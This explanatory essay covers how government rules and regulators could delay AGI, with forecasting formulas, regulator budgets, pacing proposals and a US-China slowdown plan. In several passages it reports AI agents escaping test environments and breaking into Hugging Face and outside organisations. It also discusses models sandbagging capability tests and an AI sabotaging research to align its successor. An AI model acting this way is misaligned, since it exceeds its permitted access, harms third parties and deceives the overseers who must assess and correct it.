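Suppose a full-speed forecast gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in each of the next 20 years, and there is a 50% chance of a ten-year halt that starts now. The expected delay is five years. Weighting the forecast by the chance of a halt moves the median from 10 years away to 15, and so does adding five years to every date. But the weighted forecast still gives AGI a 12.5% chance of arriving within five years, while the shifted forecast gives zero. The weighted forecast also has a longer tail, and the chance that AGI has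 arrived reaches 90% after 26 years instead of 23.

p and d must describe the same rule. The expert panel's 50% is for a restriction on a single release, which might delay AGI by months or not at all. An agreement between the US and China to limit frontier AI could cause a much longer delay, but Metaculus gave it only a 9% chance before 2029. A forecaster who expects several kinds of rule can make a delayed forecast for each, then weight these and the full-speed forecast so that the weights add up to 100%.

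The formula also uses the same p whether AGI is close or far away. If governments act mainly when AI is advancing quickly, p should be higher for early full-speed dates than for late ones. The forecaster then has to apply the formula separately to fast and slow scenarios and combine the results.

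## How forecasters can judge what regulators are able to do

The chance that governments delay AGI depends on whether they want to and whether they can. Their ability is easier to measure than their willingness, which may change after one election or frightening incident, because budgets, legal powers and response times are mostly public.

Three bodies do much of the official testing and oversight of frontier AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of the Commerce Department. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of the figures below use the old name. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department, and the AI Office is part of the European Commission.

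| Component | What to measure | US CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Can it demand information or stop a release? | No | No | Can demand documents and model access, order changes, fine companies and restrict sales |
| Staff and money | Yearly budget and number of specialists | $10 million, plus a temporary loan; under a third of the UK institute's staff | £66 million; over 100 technical staff | About 125 to 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety |
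| Access | Does it get models before release, and by right? | Before release, by agreement | Before release, by agreement | By right, but it waited months for Mythos |
| Technical skill | Flaws it finds in new models | None credited in the documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | Several credited in the same documents | No comparable public record |
| Speed | Time from an incident to binding action | Cannot take binding action | Cannot take binding action | Five to six months from the July hacks to planned formal investigations |

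### Budgets, access and skill

CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's, because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan toward CAISI's annual funding. The gap may widen, since AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October that the UK would invest another £120 million in its institute.

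The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, so $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people. Even a larger budget might not attract enough good evaluators, since they can easily earn more in industry.

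Regulators' access to models is harder to judge from outside, but delays sometimes become public. IFP found that the US agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU's AI Office waited months to test Mythos after the US imposed export controls, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. A legal right to inspect a model is less useful when another government can delay the inspection.

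Transformer offers a rough measure of technical skill. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. But the companies choose what to list, and CAISI may have reported some findings privately. Transformer also notes that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Outsiders can no longer check this from CAISI's reports, because in June the administration stopped it from publishing them.

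CAISI's influence is changing too. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials closer to the president's AI advisers. Critics fear that the move will politicise CAISI's findings, while others expect it to bring the agency more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and a warning from CAISI would then be more likely to reach the president but less likely to reach the public.

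### New laws take years, existing powers days

The AI Futures Project argues that the US government could already, with little preparation, make companies pace frontier AI. A commenter replied that a new statute would take four to six years to become an enforceable rule. Several congressional committees would have to approve the bill, and the Senate would need 60 votes to end debate. An agency would then need money and staff before it could draft a rule, collect public comments and publish a final version, which often takes another 12 to 24 months. After that, companies could sue, and a single judge could suspend the rule.

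Past laws give some support to this estimate:

| Law | Time to enactment | Time from enactment to a working rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US company accounts) | 8 months after Enron's bankruptcy | Under 1 month for the first rules |
| Dodd-Frank Act (US banking) | 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed | 41 months until regulators adopted the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading |
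| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (US) | 10 months after the Colonial Pipeline hack | Over 4 years so far |
| SB 53 (frontier AI in California) | 9 months after introduction | 3 months |
| EU AI Act | Just over 3 years after the Commission's proposal | 2 years for powers over general-purpose models |

Four years after Congress passed the cyber incident law, the government still has not settled what counts as a reportable incident, as Khan points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). An AI law could have the same problem with terms such as "severe risk". In Europe, legislators postponed parts of the AI Act after it was already in force. The rules for high-risk AI systems now start in December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products in August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under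 the microscope* (2026).

Four to six years is therefore realistic for a complicated rule whose details a regulator must work out, but too long for a law that sets simple duties or gives an existing regulator a short deadline. SB 53 took about a year in total, but it mostly requires companies to disclose information, and California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. Another reader pointed out that Congress passed emergency bills within days after the September 11 attacks and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those laws mostly gave money or powers to existing bodies, so a strict limit on AI training would probably take longer to put into practice.

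Governments can act much faster with powers they already have. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Both models returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice, although an executive order from the same month disclaims any licensing requirement.

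CAISI had little to do with the decision. It seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A forecaster who looked only at CAISI's budget and powers would have thought such a fast intervention very unlikely.

But the order lasted only 19 days, and it restricted access to finished models. A limit on training or internal research would be much harder to keep up, because the government would need to know what companies were running in their data centres month after month. Such a limit might also fail in court. The commenter on the AI Futures Project's post considered two other laws that a president might use, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court has ruled that the emergency powers act does not authorise peacetime tariffs.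 The Defense Production Act is meant to increase production, so using it to restrict data centres would be a new and risky interpretation. The commenter did not discuss export controls, which have now worked at least once.

### The EU's powers and the dispute over internal testing

Of the three bodies, only the AI Office can punish a developer. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also interview company staff and cut off access to the EU market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

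Few people are available to use these powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The New Indian Express puts the total at about 125. The Commission has proposed 38 more positions, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

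The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its first real test concerns hacks that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

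The Commission plans to open formal investigations in December, though this may slip to January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies. Five or six months between an incident and an investigation is fast for a new regulator. But if AI capabilities double every few months, the models that caused the incident will be well out of date before the Commission can reach a decision.

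The companies may also argue that the law does not apply, because both sets of hacks happened during testing and the AI Act has an exemption for research. Four EU lawmakers, including Brando Benifei, who led the parliament's negotiations on the act, say that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. The Commission replies that it can enforce the law from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said, more narrowly, that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would once a model escaped and affected the market.

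The Commission's second legal argument rests on Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from development, as well as from sale and use. Bloomberg's sources say the hacks could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission wins on this point, it could ask how companies contain models they have not released.

This dispute matters for timeline forecasts because companies will probably reach milestones such as the Automated Coder internally before they sell the system. If the lawmakers' reading is right, a company could build AGI without the AI Act applying until the system was released or escaped. If the Commission's reading is right, the Commission could demand better containment earlier, but it is unclear whether it could limit how capable an internal model becomes. The AI Office's strong powers are therefore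 better evidence for delays to release than for delays to AGI itself.

### When the evaluator misses its deadline

In June, OpenAI proposed a US law that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI ran out of time, staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan observes that the requirement would constrain companies least when CAISI was most overloaded.

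Suppose companies release 20 frontier models a year and CAISI can evaluate 15 of them on time. Under OpenAI's proposal, five models a year would reach the public without a completed evaluation, and none would be delayed. If companies needed approval before release, those five would have to wait, and after two years the queue would hold ten models, which would take CAISI eight months to evaluate. A staff shortage therefore weakens a rule that lets companies proceed by default, but lengthens delays under a rule that requires approval.

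Before deciding what a regulator's small budget implies, a forecaster should check what the bill says will happen if the regulator doesn't act in time. Khan suggests a compromise in which a missed deadline leads to a limited extension. Anthropic has proposed a system modelled on US aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests.

More money would not remove every obstacle. Evaluating a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so Khan expects the main shortages to be expert staff and secure facilities for classified work. There is also no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop such measures with the companies it evaluates. The plan also relies on a supply of qualified private auditors that does not yet exist, although Khan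 notes that government staff could do the audits because there are only about five frontier developers.

The order in which a law's provisions take effect also matters. OpenAI's proposal would replace state laws on frontier safety with a federal system. If Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI's tests were ready, companies would face weaker rules for some years, even though Congress had just passed an AI safety law.

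### What compute thresholds miss

Regulators with few staff need a simple way to decide which models to examine, and training compute has been the usual choice. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). A US executive order set its threshold ten times higher, but President Trump has since revoked the order.

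Thresholds based on training compute work best when companies improve AI mainly by training larger models on more data. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these thresholds track capability less closely when progress comes from elsewhere. For example, a reasoning model can solve harder problems by using more compute on each answer, which does not count towards its original training run. Caputo also suspected that larger training runs were reaching their limits, but the argument holds even if they were not.

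Better algorithms cause a similar problem. Suppose training a model takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations this year, and researchers cut the compute needed for the same capability to a third by next year. An equally capable new model then takes about 0.7 × 10²⁵ operations and falls below the EU's threshold. Lowering the threshold every year would help, but it would also bring in more small developers, and the regulator would need more staff to check them.

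The European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, even if it falls below the compute threshold. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the law suggests, because an office with few staff needs a clear cutoff. For now the leading companies are easy to identify, and GPT-4 was already large enough to qualify. The threshold is less useful for detecting faster progress inside those companies, because thousands of AI agents could run small experiments that each fall far below it and still produce the methods for a much more capable model.

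### Assessors inside the companies

A government that cannot see this internal work might rely on outside experts with access to it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

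These assessors can make up for much of what governments lack in access and technical skill. CAISI, with its small staff and a ban on publishing, would have struggled to match METR's investigation at Anthropic.

The assessors have no legal powers, however. They cannot stop a training run or fine a company, and the company can end their access. One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposals warned that a company might cooperate while the findings had little effect on it, then restrict access once an audit threatened to limit its training. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners who work inside banks, but another reader replied that banks are legally required to admit their examiners.

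Forecasters can look for three signs that embedded assessors would help a government enforce a rule: the law guarantees the assessors access, the government receives their unredacted findings, and an official has the power to act on those findings. Without these conditions, the assessors mainly improve the evidence that governments and forecasters use to make decisions.

### From capacity to a probability

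The previous section used p for the chance that governments delay AGI. For any particular rule, p can be broken down as

p = chance of adoption × chance that it is ready in time × chance of enforcement.

Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones having happened. "Ready in time" means that the rule is working before AGI would arrive if development were not slowed. This depends mostly on the regulator's legal powers, staffing and speed, while enforcement depends more on access and technical skill. The rule must also be able to delay AGI itself.

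The figures below are purely illustrative. They compare a new US statute with the use of existing powers, for two possible full-speed dates:

| Route | AGI at full speed | Adopted | Ready in time | Enforced | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | End of 2028 | 40% | 10% | 60% | 2.4% |
| New statute | End of 2031 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 12% |
| Existing powers | End of 2028 | 30% | 90% | 40% | 10.8% |
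| Existing powers | End of 2031 | 30% | 95% | 40% | 11.4% |

The 50% comes from the commenter's estimate. If Congress started in December 2026 and the process took four to six years, with every length equally likely, the rule would have an even chance of working by the end of 2031. The 10% for 2028 allows for an unusually fast law. The estimated chance of enforcement is lower for existing powers because they are more open to legal challenge and were not designed for monitoring AI research.

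The two routes can overlap, since a government might issue an emergency order and later replace it with a statute. The chance that at least one works is therefore between the larger of their two probabilities and the sum of both, or 10.8% to 13.2% for 2028 and 12% to 23.4% for 2031. For early AGI dates, nearly all the chance comes from powers that governments already have. A bill to expand CAISI matters more to a forecaster who expects AGI in the 2030s.

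As with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten factors, multiplying separate guesses can give too low a result. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of an AI disaster or near miss that alarms governments:

| | Chance of this case | Adopted | Ready in time | Enforced | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 70% | 10% | 50% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Alarm | 30% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 44.8% |

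Weighting the two cases gives an overall p of about 14%. If the forecaster instead averages each column first, the chances are 31%, 56% and 45%, which multiply to about 8%. This is too low because the averages include the weak enforcement expected in calm times, when governments probably wouldn't have adopted the rule. A forecaster should picture a government alarmed enough to adopt the rule and then ask how quickly and firmly that government would apply it.

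## How much a rule would slow AI development

A forecaster who accounts for regulation needs to estimate how long it would delay AI development, as well as how likely that delay is. Few timeline models have a variable for laws, so the forecaster has to express each rule as a change in a variable the model does have, usually the compute available for research and training or the speed of research. For example, a chip tax reduces compute, while a ban on using the newest AI for research slows research.

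### A one-time cut or a limit on growth

If governments tax AI chips at 100% and companies spend as much as they would have without the tax, each company can buy half as many chips. Once it has replaced its older chips, it has half the compute it would otherwise have had. But its budget keeps growing, and if its compute grows 2.2-fold a year (a rate chosen for illustration), it doubles in about 10.5 months. The tax therefore puts the company about 10.5 months behind, and that delay doesn't grow over time.

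A rule that holds growth to 1.5-fold a year does more harm the longer it lasts:

| Compute needed | No rule | 100% chip tax | Growth limited to 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.9 years | 3.8 years | 5.7 years |
| 100 times today's | 5.8 years | 6.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 1,000 times today's | 8.8 years | 9.6 years | 17.0 years |

A tax could have the same effect as the limit only if it rose fast enough to make chips about 47% more expensive each year.

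The table counts only hardware. Better algorithms would bring all the dates forward, but a limit on growth also slows algorithmic progress, because researchers have fewer chips for experiments. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, AI's time horizon would take nearly twice as long to double under this limit.

In one run of the AI Futures Model with older settings of Kokotajlo's, stopping growth in compute for experiments and training at the start of 2027 delayed the Automated Coder from 2030 to 2039. It also lengthened the gap between the Automated Coder and superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper) from 1.33 years to well over five. The delay depends heavily on when growth stops. Kokotajlo's August median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, and a stop that begins only months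 before a milestone can't delay it by nine years.

### A tenfold cut in research compute

The AI Futures Project estimated that progress would be about 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8, if a company suddenly lost 90% of its research compute. Research compute here includes the compute used for experiments, AI agents that do research, and final training runs.

The calculation required changing the usual models. GATE and Davidson's takeoff model multiply all the compute ever used for training by the efficiency of today's software. This works while trends are smooth but handles a sudden cut in compute badly. If the forecaster removes nine-tenths of the accumulated compute, the company's best AI immediately becomes much worse in the forecast, although the company still has it. If the forecaster instead slows the accumulation, every new algorithm improves all past training without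 using any new compute, so the cut seems to slow progress by half or less.

In the modified model, an algorithm improves only the training that comes after it. Let X be the effective compute accumulated in a company's best model, T the training compute it adds each year, and S the efficiency of its software at that time. Then

change in X per year = T × S,

so X grows at the rate T × S ÷ X. Right after a tenfold cut, T is a tenth of what it was, and so is the growth rate. But software is still improving faster than that. Each unit of training compute therefore achieves more and more, and growth recovers until X and S are growing at the same rate, s. From then on,

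X = T × S ÷ s.

Software improves by the same rule as in Whitfill and colleagues' model:

s = R ÷ S^b,

where R is research effort and b sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses it too. R is proportional to research compute raised to the power e. If e is 0.5, for example, a hundredfold cut in compute reduces research effort tenfold.

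Now compare two companies at the same level of capability, one with all its compute (marked 0) and one whose compute is k times smaller (marked 1). Since X is the same for both,

T × S₀ ÷ s₀ = (T ÷ k) × S₁ ÷ s₁.

Let N be the slowdown, s₀ ÷ s₁. Rearranging gives

S₁ ÷ S₀ = k ÷ N.

The company with less compute needs software that is k ÷ N times as efficient to reach the same capability. It is also further along the path on which improvements get harder. The software rule therefore slows it down twice, once through lower research effort and once through harder problems:

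N = k^e × (k ÷ N)^b.

Solving for N gives

N = k^((e + b) ÷ (1 + b)).

If b is zero, improvements never get harder and N is k^e, which reflects only the loss of research effort. If b is extremely large, software hardly improves, so progress comes only from training compute and N is k, the full size of the cut.

If e is 0.5 and b is 1, as an illustration, a tenfold cut in compute gives N = 10^0.75, or about 5.6. The company needs software 1.8 times as efficient at each level of capability, and progress that would have taken two years takes more than eleven. The project's median of 6 corresponds to a b of about 1.25 if e stays at 0.5. A forecaster who thinks researchers would be only 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute would set e to 0.4, which gives a slowdown of 5 when b is 1.

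On Lawfare's podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo guessed that cutting compute tenfold would slow progress about threefold. That is close to the result with e at 0.5 and b at zero, so he may have been thinking only of the direct effect on research.

The interval from 3.5 to 8 is wide mainly because nobody knows how fast software is improving today. The value of e is also uncertain, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that there is no good estimate of how much experiments and insight depend on each other in AI research. If researchers can do little without experiments, e rises towards 1 as compute gets scarcer, and a deep cut in compute slows progress more than the formula predicts. The model also treats all training as one continuous run, so a company that had to train a new kind of model from scratch would lose more time than it predicts.

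The sixfold slowdown lasts only as long as compute stays low, because the estimate compares two companies whose compute no longer grows. If a company loses 90% of its compute but can still increase the rest 2.2-fold a year, it regains its original compute after 2.9 years and has better software by then, so the cut delays it by at most 2.9 years. A rule that cuts compute once and then lets it grow therefore has much the same effect as the chip tax.

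### Four ways to pace AI companies

In July 2026, many of the people building frontier AI signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter urging the US government to work with other countries on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei among the first signatories. A day later, the letter had 1,224 signatories and endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

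The letter's signatories wanted tools for a slowdown to be available in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they also acknowledged no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House. This makes a rule more likely, but a forecaster can't calculate a delay without knowing which rule. IFP's proposal, for example, would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and move compute and staff to other work only after a company crossed one, so it would cause no delay before then.

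AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the week after the letter, proposes four rules that the US could apply by itself:

| Rule | What it changes in a model | Where it slows progress most |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stops frontier training | At whatever level AI has reached when the pause starts |
| At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | Cuts research compute | At relatively low levels of capability |
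| No AI research with models less than nine months old | Cuts research speed | At high levels, especially if progress is fast |
| Cap on assessed risk, for example 1% a month | Slows or stops whatever assessors find too dangerous | Mostly at high levels, where the risk is greater |

The pause on training new frontier models is meant as a stopgap. Companies could still earn money by using all their compute to serve customers. The project concedes that they might also generate training data in advance and that their engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run. This work could make the first stronger model after the pause arrive sooner. If a company used a 12-month pause to save three months on its next model, the net delay would be nine months. Forecasters who add the full length of a pause to their dates are therefore likely to add too much. *How should you slow down AI progress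 if it becomes necessary?*, on the blog felipecalerof, argues that six-month training pauses, data-centre moratoriums and taxes on AI output would all have significant downsides.

The minimum shares leave 5% of compute for making AI more capable. The project assumes that safety research also advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. If a company would otherwise have used 60% of its compute for research, its effective research compute falls sixfold. With e at 0.5 and b at 1, progress becomes 3.8 times slower. In one of the project's examples, AI takes 18 months at full speed to get from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Under the rule, this would take nearly six years if the company's total compute stayed the same. But if total compute grew 2.2-fold a year, research compute would return to its old level after 2.3 years, so the rule could not delay AI by more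 than 2.3 years. To keep progress slow, the government would have to raise the minimum shares over time. The project recommends adjusting them according to regular measurements of AI capability.

Companies could cheat in several ways. They could pay an outside firm to generate training data with their own models and then buy the data back, so the project would ban such purchases, along with training on customer data. They could also describe ordinary research as safety research. To discourage this, the project would make them publish the code and results, so a company that used this compute to make its AI more capable would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, full publication could make the safety work less relevant, since companies wouldn't want to use their best secret methods in it. The project therefore suggests starting the share at about 5%, with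 some exceptions to publication, and raising it to 25% once the system works.

A company might also train its models to do badly on capability tests to keep the government from tightening the rules. The project expects auditors to catch this by giving the models extra training on research tasks and by having AI systems check the company's records. Auditors could plausibly catch large-scale cheating this way, but only if they have deep access that companies cannot withdraw.

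The nine-month age limit matters little while AI improves slowly, because an older model is nearly as good as the newest one. It matters more as AI gets better at research. Suppose the gain in coding speed from the newest models doubles every five months, as in Kokotajlo's August estimate. A nine-month-old model then gives about 29% of the newest model's gain. When the newest model makes engineers twice as fast, the older one makes them about 1.3 times as fast, so the rule reduces their speed by about a third. When the newest model makes them 20 times as fast, the older one makes them about 6.5 times as fast, a reduction of about two-thirds. In practice the rule would also slow the arrival of new models, which would narrow the gap.

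The AI Futures Project likes this rule partly because it would barely slow development if AI turns out to speed up research only slightly, so people who doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion could support it. The rule also delays the point at which an AI could sabotage research and align its successor to its own goals. One reader of the project's proposals objected that companies would build up capability for nine months without seeing how their new models behaved in real research. The same reader thought the end of training would be hard to define, because companies often keep training a model after its release. If each update restarted the nine months, companies would have a reason to put off safety fixes.

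**The risk cap** is the project's preferred long-term rule. Independent assessors with access like an employee's would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the company would have to stay below a limit. In the project's example, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and the rule reduces this to about 40%. With three leading companies and 18 months, that works out at 0.9% per company per month, or roughly the 1% in the table. If the rule stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the limit would have to be closer to 0.6%. (US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.)

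This rule would slow AI development most when the risk was highest, and a company could move faster by adopting safer methods. But the length of the delay can't be calculated in advance, because it depends on future judgements of risk. Companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. According to the project itself, a badly run version could crowd out simpler rules that are harder to cheat.

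Pacing rules that start early delay the Automated Coder a good deal but lengthen the later stages less. The project's members are confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder, but they disagree about whether to start now. A rule that begins at the Automated Coder doesn't delay it, so forecasts for that milestone should stay the same even if the rule is certain to be adopted.

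### How foreign rivals limit the delay

A common objection to national rules is that China would overtake the US. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped. Chinese developers would slow down too, because they train on the answers of American models and use American algorithms. On this estimate, the US can delay frontier AI development by about a year before it has to choose between speeding up and losing its lead.

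The project also replies that China might adopt similar rules for its own safety, and that American experience would help if the two countries later made a deal. It adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If they race ahead, China may steal a superhuman AI soon after they build it, whereas a slower pace would give the companies time to improve security. The security argument works only if they use the time that way.

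A national rule can delay the first AGI anywhere in the world only until a rival in another country builds it. Suppose American companies would reach AGI in January 2029 without a US rule and in January 2033 with it. If a Chinese company would reach AGI in January 2030, the rule delays the first AGI by one year. Adding four years to the forecast would give the date of the first American AGI.

The delay could be shorter than the estimated one year if China is better at discovering its own algorithms than the project assumes. It could be longer if China has too few chips to use what it learns.

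### Plan A, an international slowdown

An agreement between the US and China could last much longer. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes one under which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes co-author Thomas Larsen, who wants AI development to happen over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

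Kokotajlo explained on Lawfare's podcast how the agreement would work. New chips would go to data centres with inspectors from the US, China and other countries. All research and training there would be public, so each side could check that the other was complying. People's conversations with AI would stay private and be handled in separate data centres, where the connections between chips would be so slow that training would be very inefficient. Publishing research would also help more companies and countries catch up, making it harder for one of them to gain control of the most powerful AI.

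Under Plan A, AI would keep improving, and by 2035 it would be as good as top human professionals in practically every field. The plan therefore delays AGI, as most people define it, by about half as long as it delays superintelligence. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year. A forecaster who models Plan A as a complete stop until 2040 would put AGI years too late.

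A stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would halt dangerous advances until AI development could continue safely, while people kept using present-day AI. The US and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and tracked AI chips. Because this halt has no fixed end, it could last much longer than Plan A's delay. A contributor to *AI 2040* would instead restrict the supply of compute and let research on algorithms continue, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

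If a long agreement collapses, AI development may resume faster than before. Under Plan A, countries keep building data centres, so there may be a hundred times as much compute when the deal breaks down as when it began. Kokotajlo estimates that this would make AI research about ten times faster. A takeoff that would have taken 18 months before the agreement could then take less than two months. Forecasts that assume progress resumes at its old speed would therefore predict too slow a takeoff.

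To prevent this, Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction". Both countries would have switches that could destroy the new data centres if the agreement failed, leaving roughly the compute that existed at the start. In case either side distrusted the switches, Kokotajlo also suggested that the US could build its data centres in Mongolia and China its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

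A country might also cheat by running a hidden project. One reader calculated that such a project in the scenario would reach superintelligence only around 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years to do what had been one year's work. A lack of compute could explain much of the difference. With e at 0.5 and b at 1, a project with a hundredth of the compute would progress about 32 times more slowly, although it could save time by copying published algorithms.

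In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader asked about the possibility of a hidden project discovering a brain-like design that needs far less compute. The reply was that such leaps have been rare and that nothing in Plan A seems to make them more likely. But Plan A gives researchers many more years to look for such a design, with help from much more capable AI. Leaps may therefore be more frequent in the 2030s than in the past, and forecasters should leave some chance that superintelligence arrives well before 2040 even if the agreement holds.

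After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18%. Because of the same incident, he lowered the chance he gave to the US racing ahead without slowing down, from 30% to 20%.

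## Rules and delays that affect the use of AI

Pacing rules apply to the companies that build AI, but far more rules apply to the organisations that want to use it, such as hospitals, law firms and banks. Rules on use can delay economic change by years without changing the date of AGI. A commenter on *Updating my AI timelines* thought that regulation would delay the broad use of AI much more than the point at which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Rules that slowed development would delay that point too, but the commenter expected those to be much harder for governments to introduce.

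### Licensing, liability and approval

Licensing rules limit the use of AI when they require a person to approve its work, because that person's time is limited. Suppose the law requires a doctor to check every diagnosis, and AI does the rest of the work, cutting the doctor's time per case from 30 minutes to six. Each doctor can then handle five times as many cases, but a much better AI wouldn't raise that number unless it also made checking faster.

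Liability delays the use of AI when the expected damages exceed the savings. If AI saves a company $200 per case but makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, and each mistake costs $300,000 in damages, the company loses $100 per case on average and won't use it. If the error rate halves, the company gains $50 per case. Delays from liability therefore shrink as AI gets more reliable, while a licensing rule stays in place until somebody changes the law.

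Safety approval delays each new product. If approval takes two years and every major update needs separate approval, hospitals will always be using AI that is at least two years old.

AI research is the use of AI that matters most for timelines, and it is among the least regulated. It requires no professional licence, and a company needs no safety approval to let its newest model write code for the next one. Slow adoption in other fields can still delay AGI by reducing AI companies' revenue and investment in them.

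How much a rule adds to the diffusion gap depends on what companies can do while they wait. Suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2030 and companies need six years to reorganise before AI does half of knowledge work. If a five-year approval process has to finish before they can start, they reach that point at the end of 2041. If they can reorganise during the approval process, they reach it at the end of 2036, the same date as without the rule.

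### The 69-year gap in the researcher survey

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that do so in every occupation, which they call the full automation of labour. The gap looks like a direct measure of slow adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe the later milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

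The survey's wording contradicts this. Both questions included instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, so a law against AI surgeons should not have changed either answer. Taken literally, the two questions are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

The gap is not a quirk of one year, either. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, already put full automation 122 years away:

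| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
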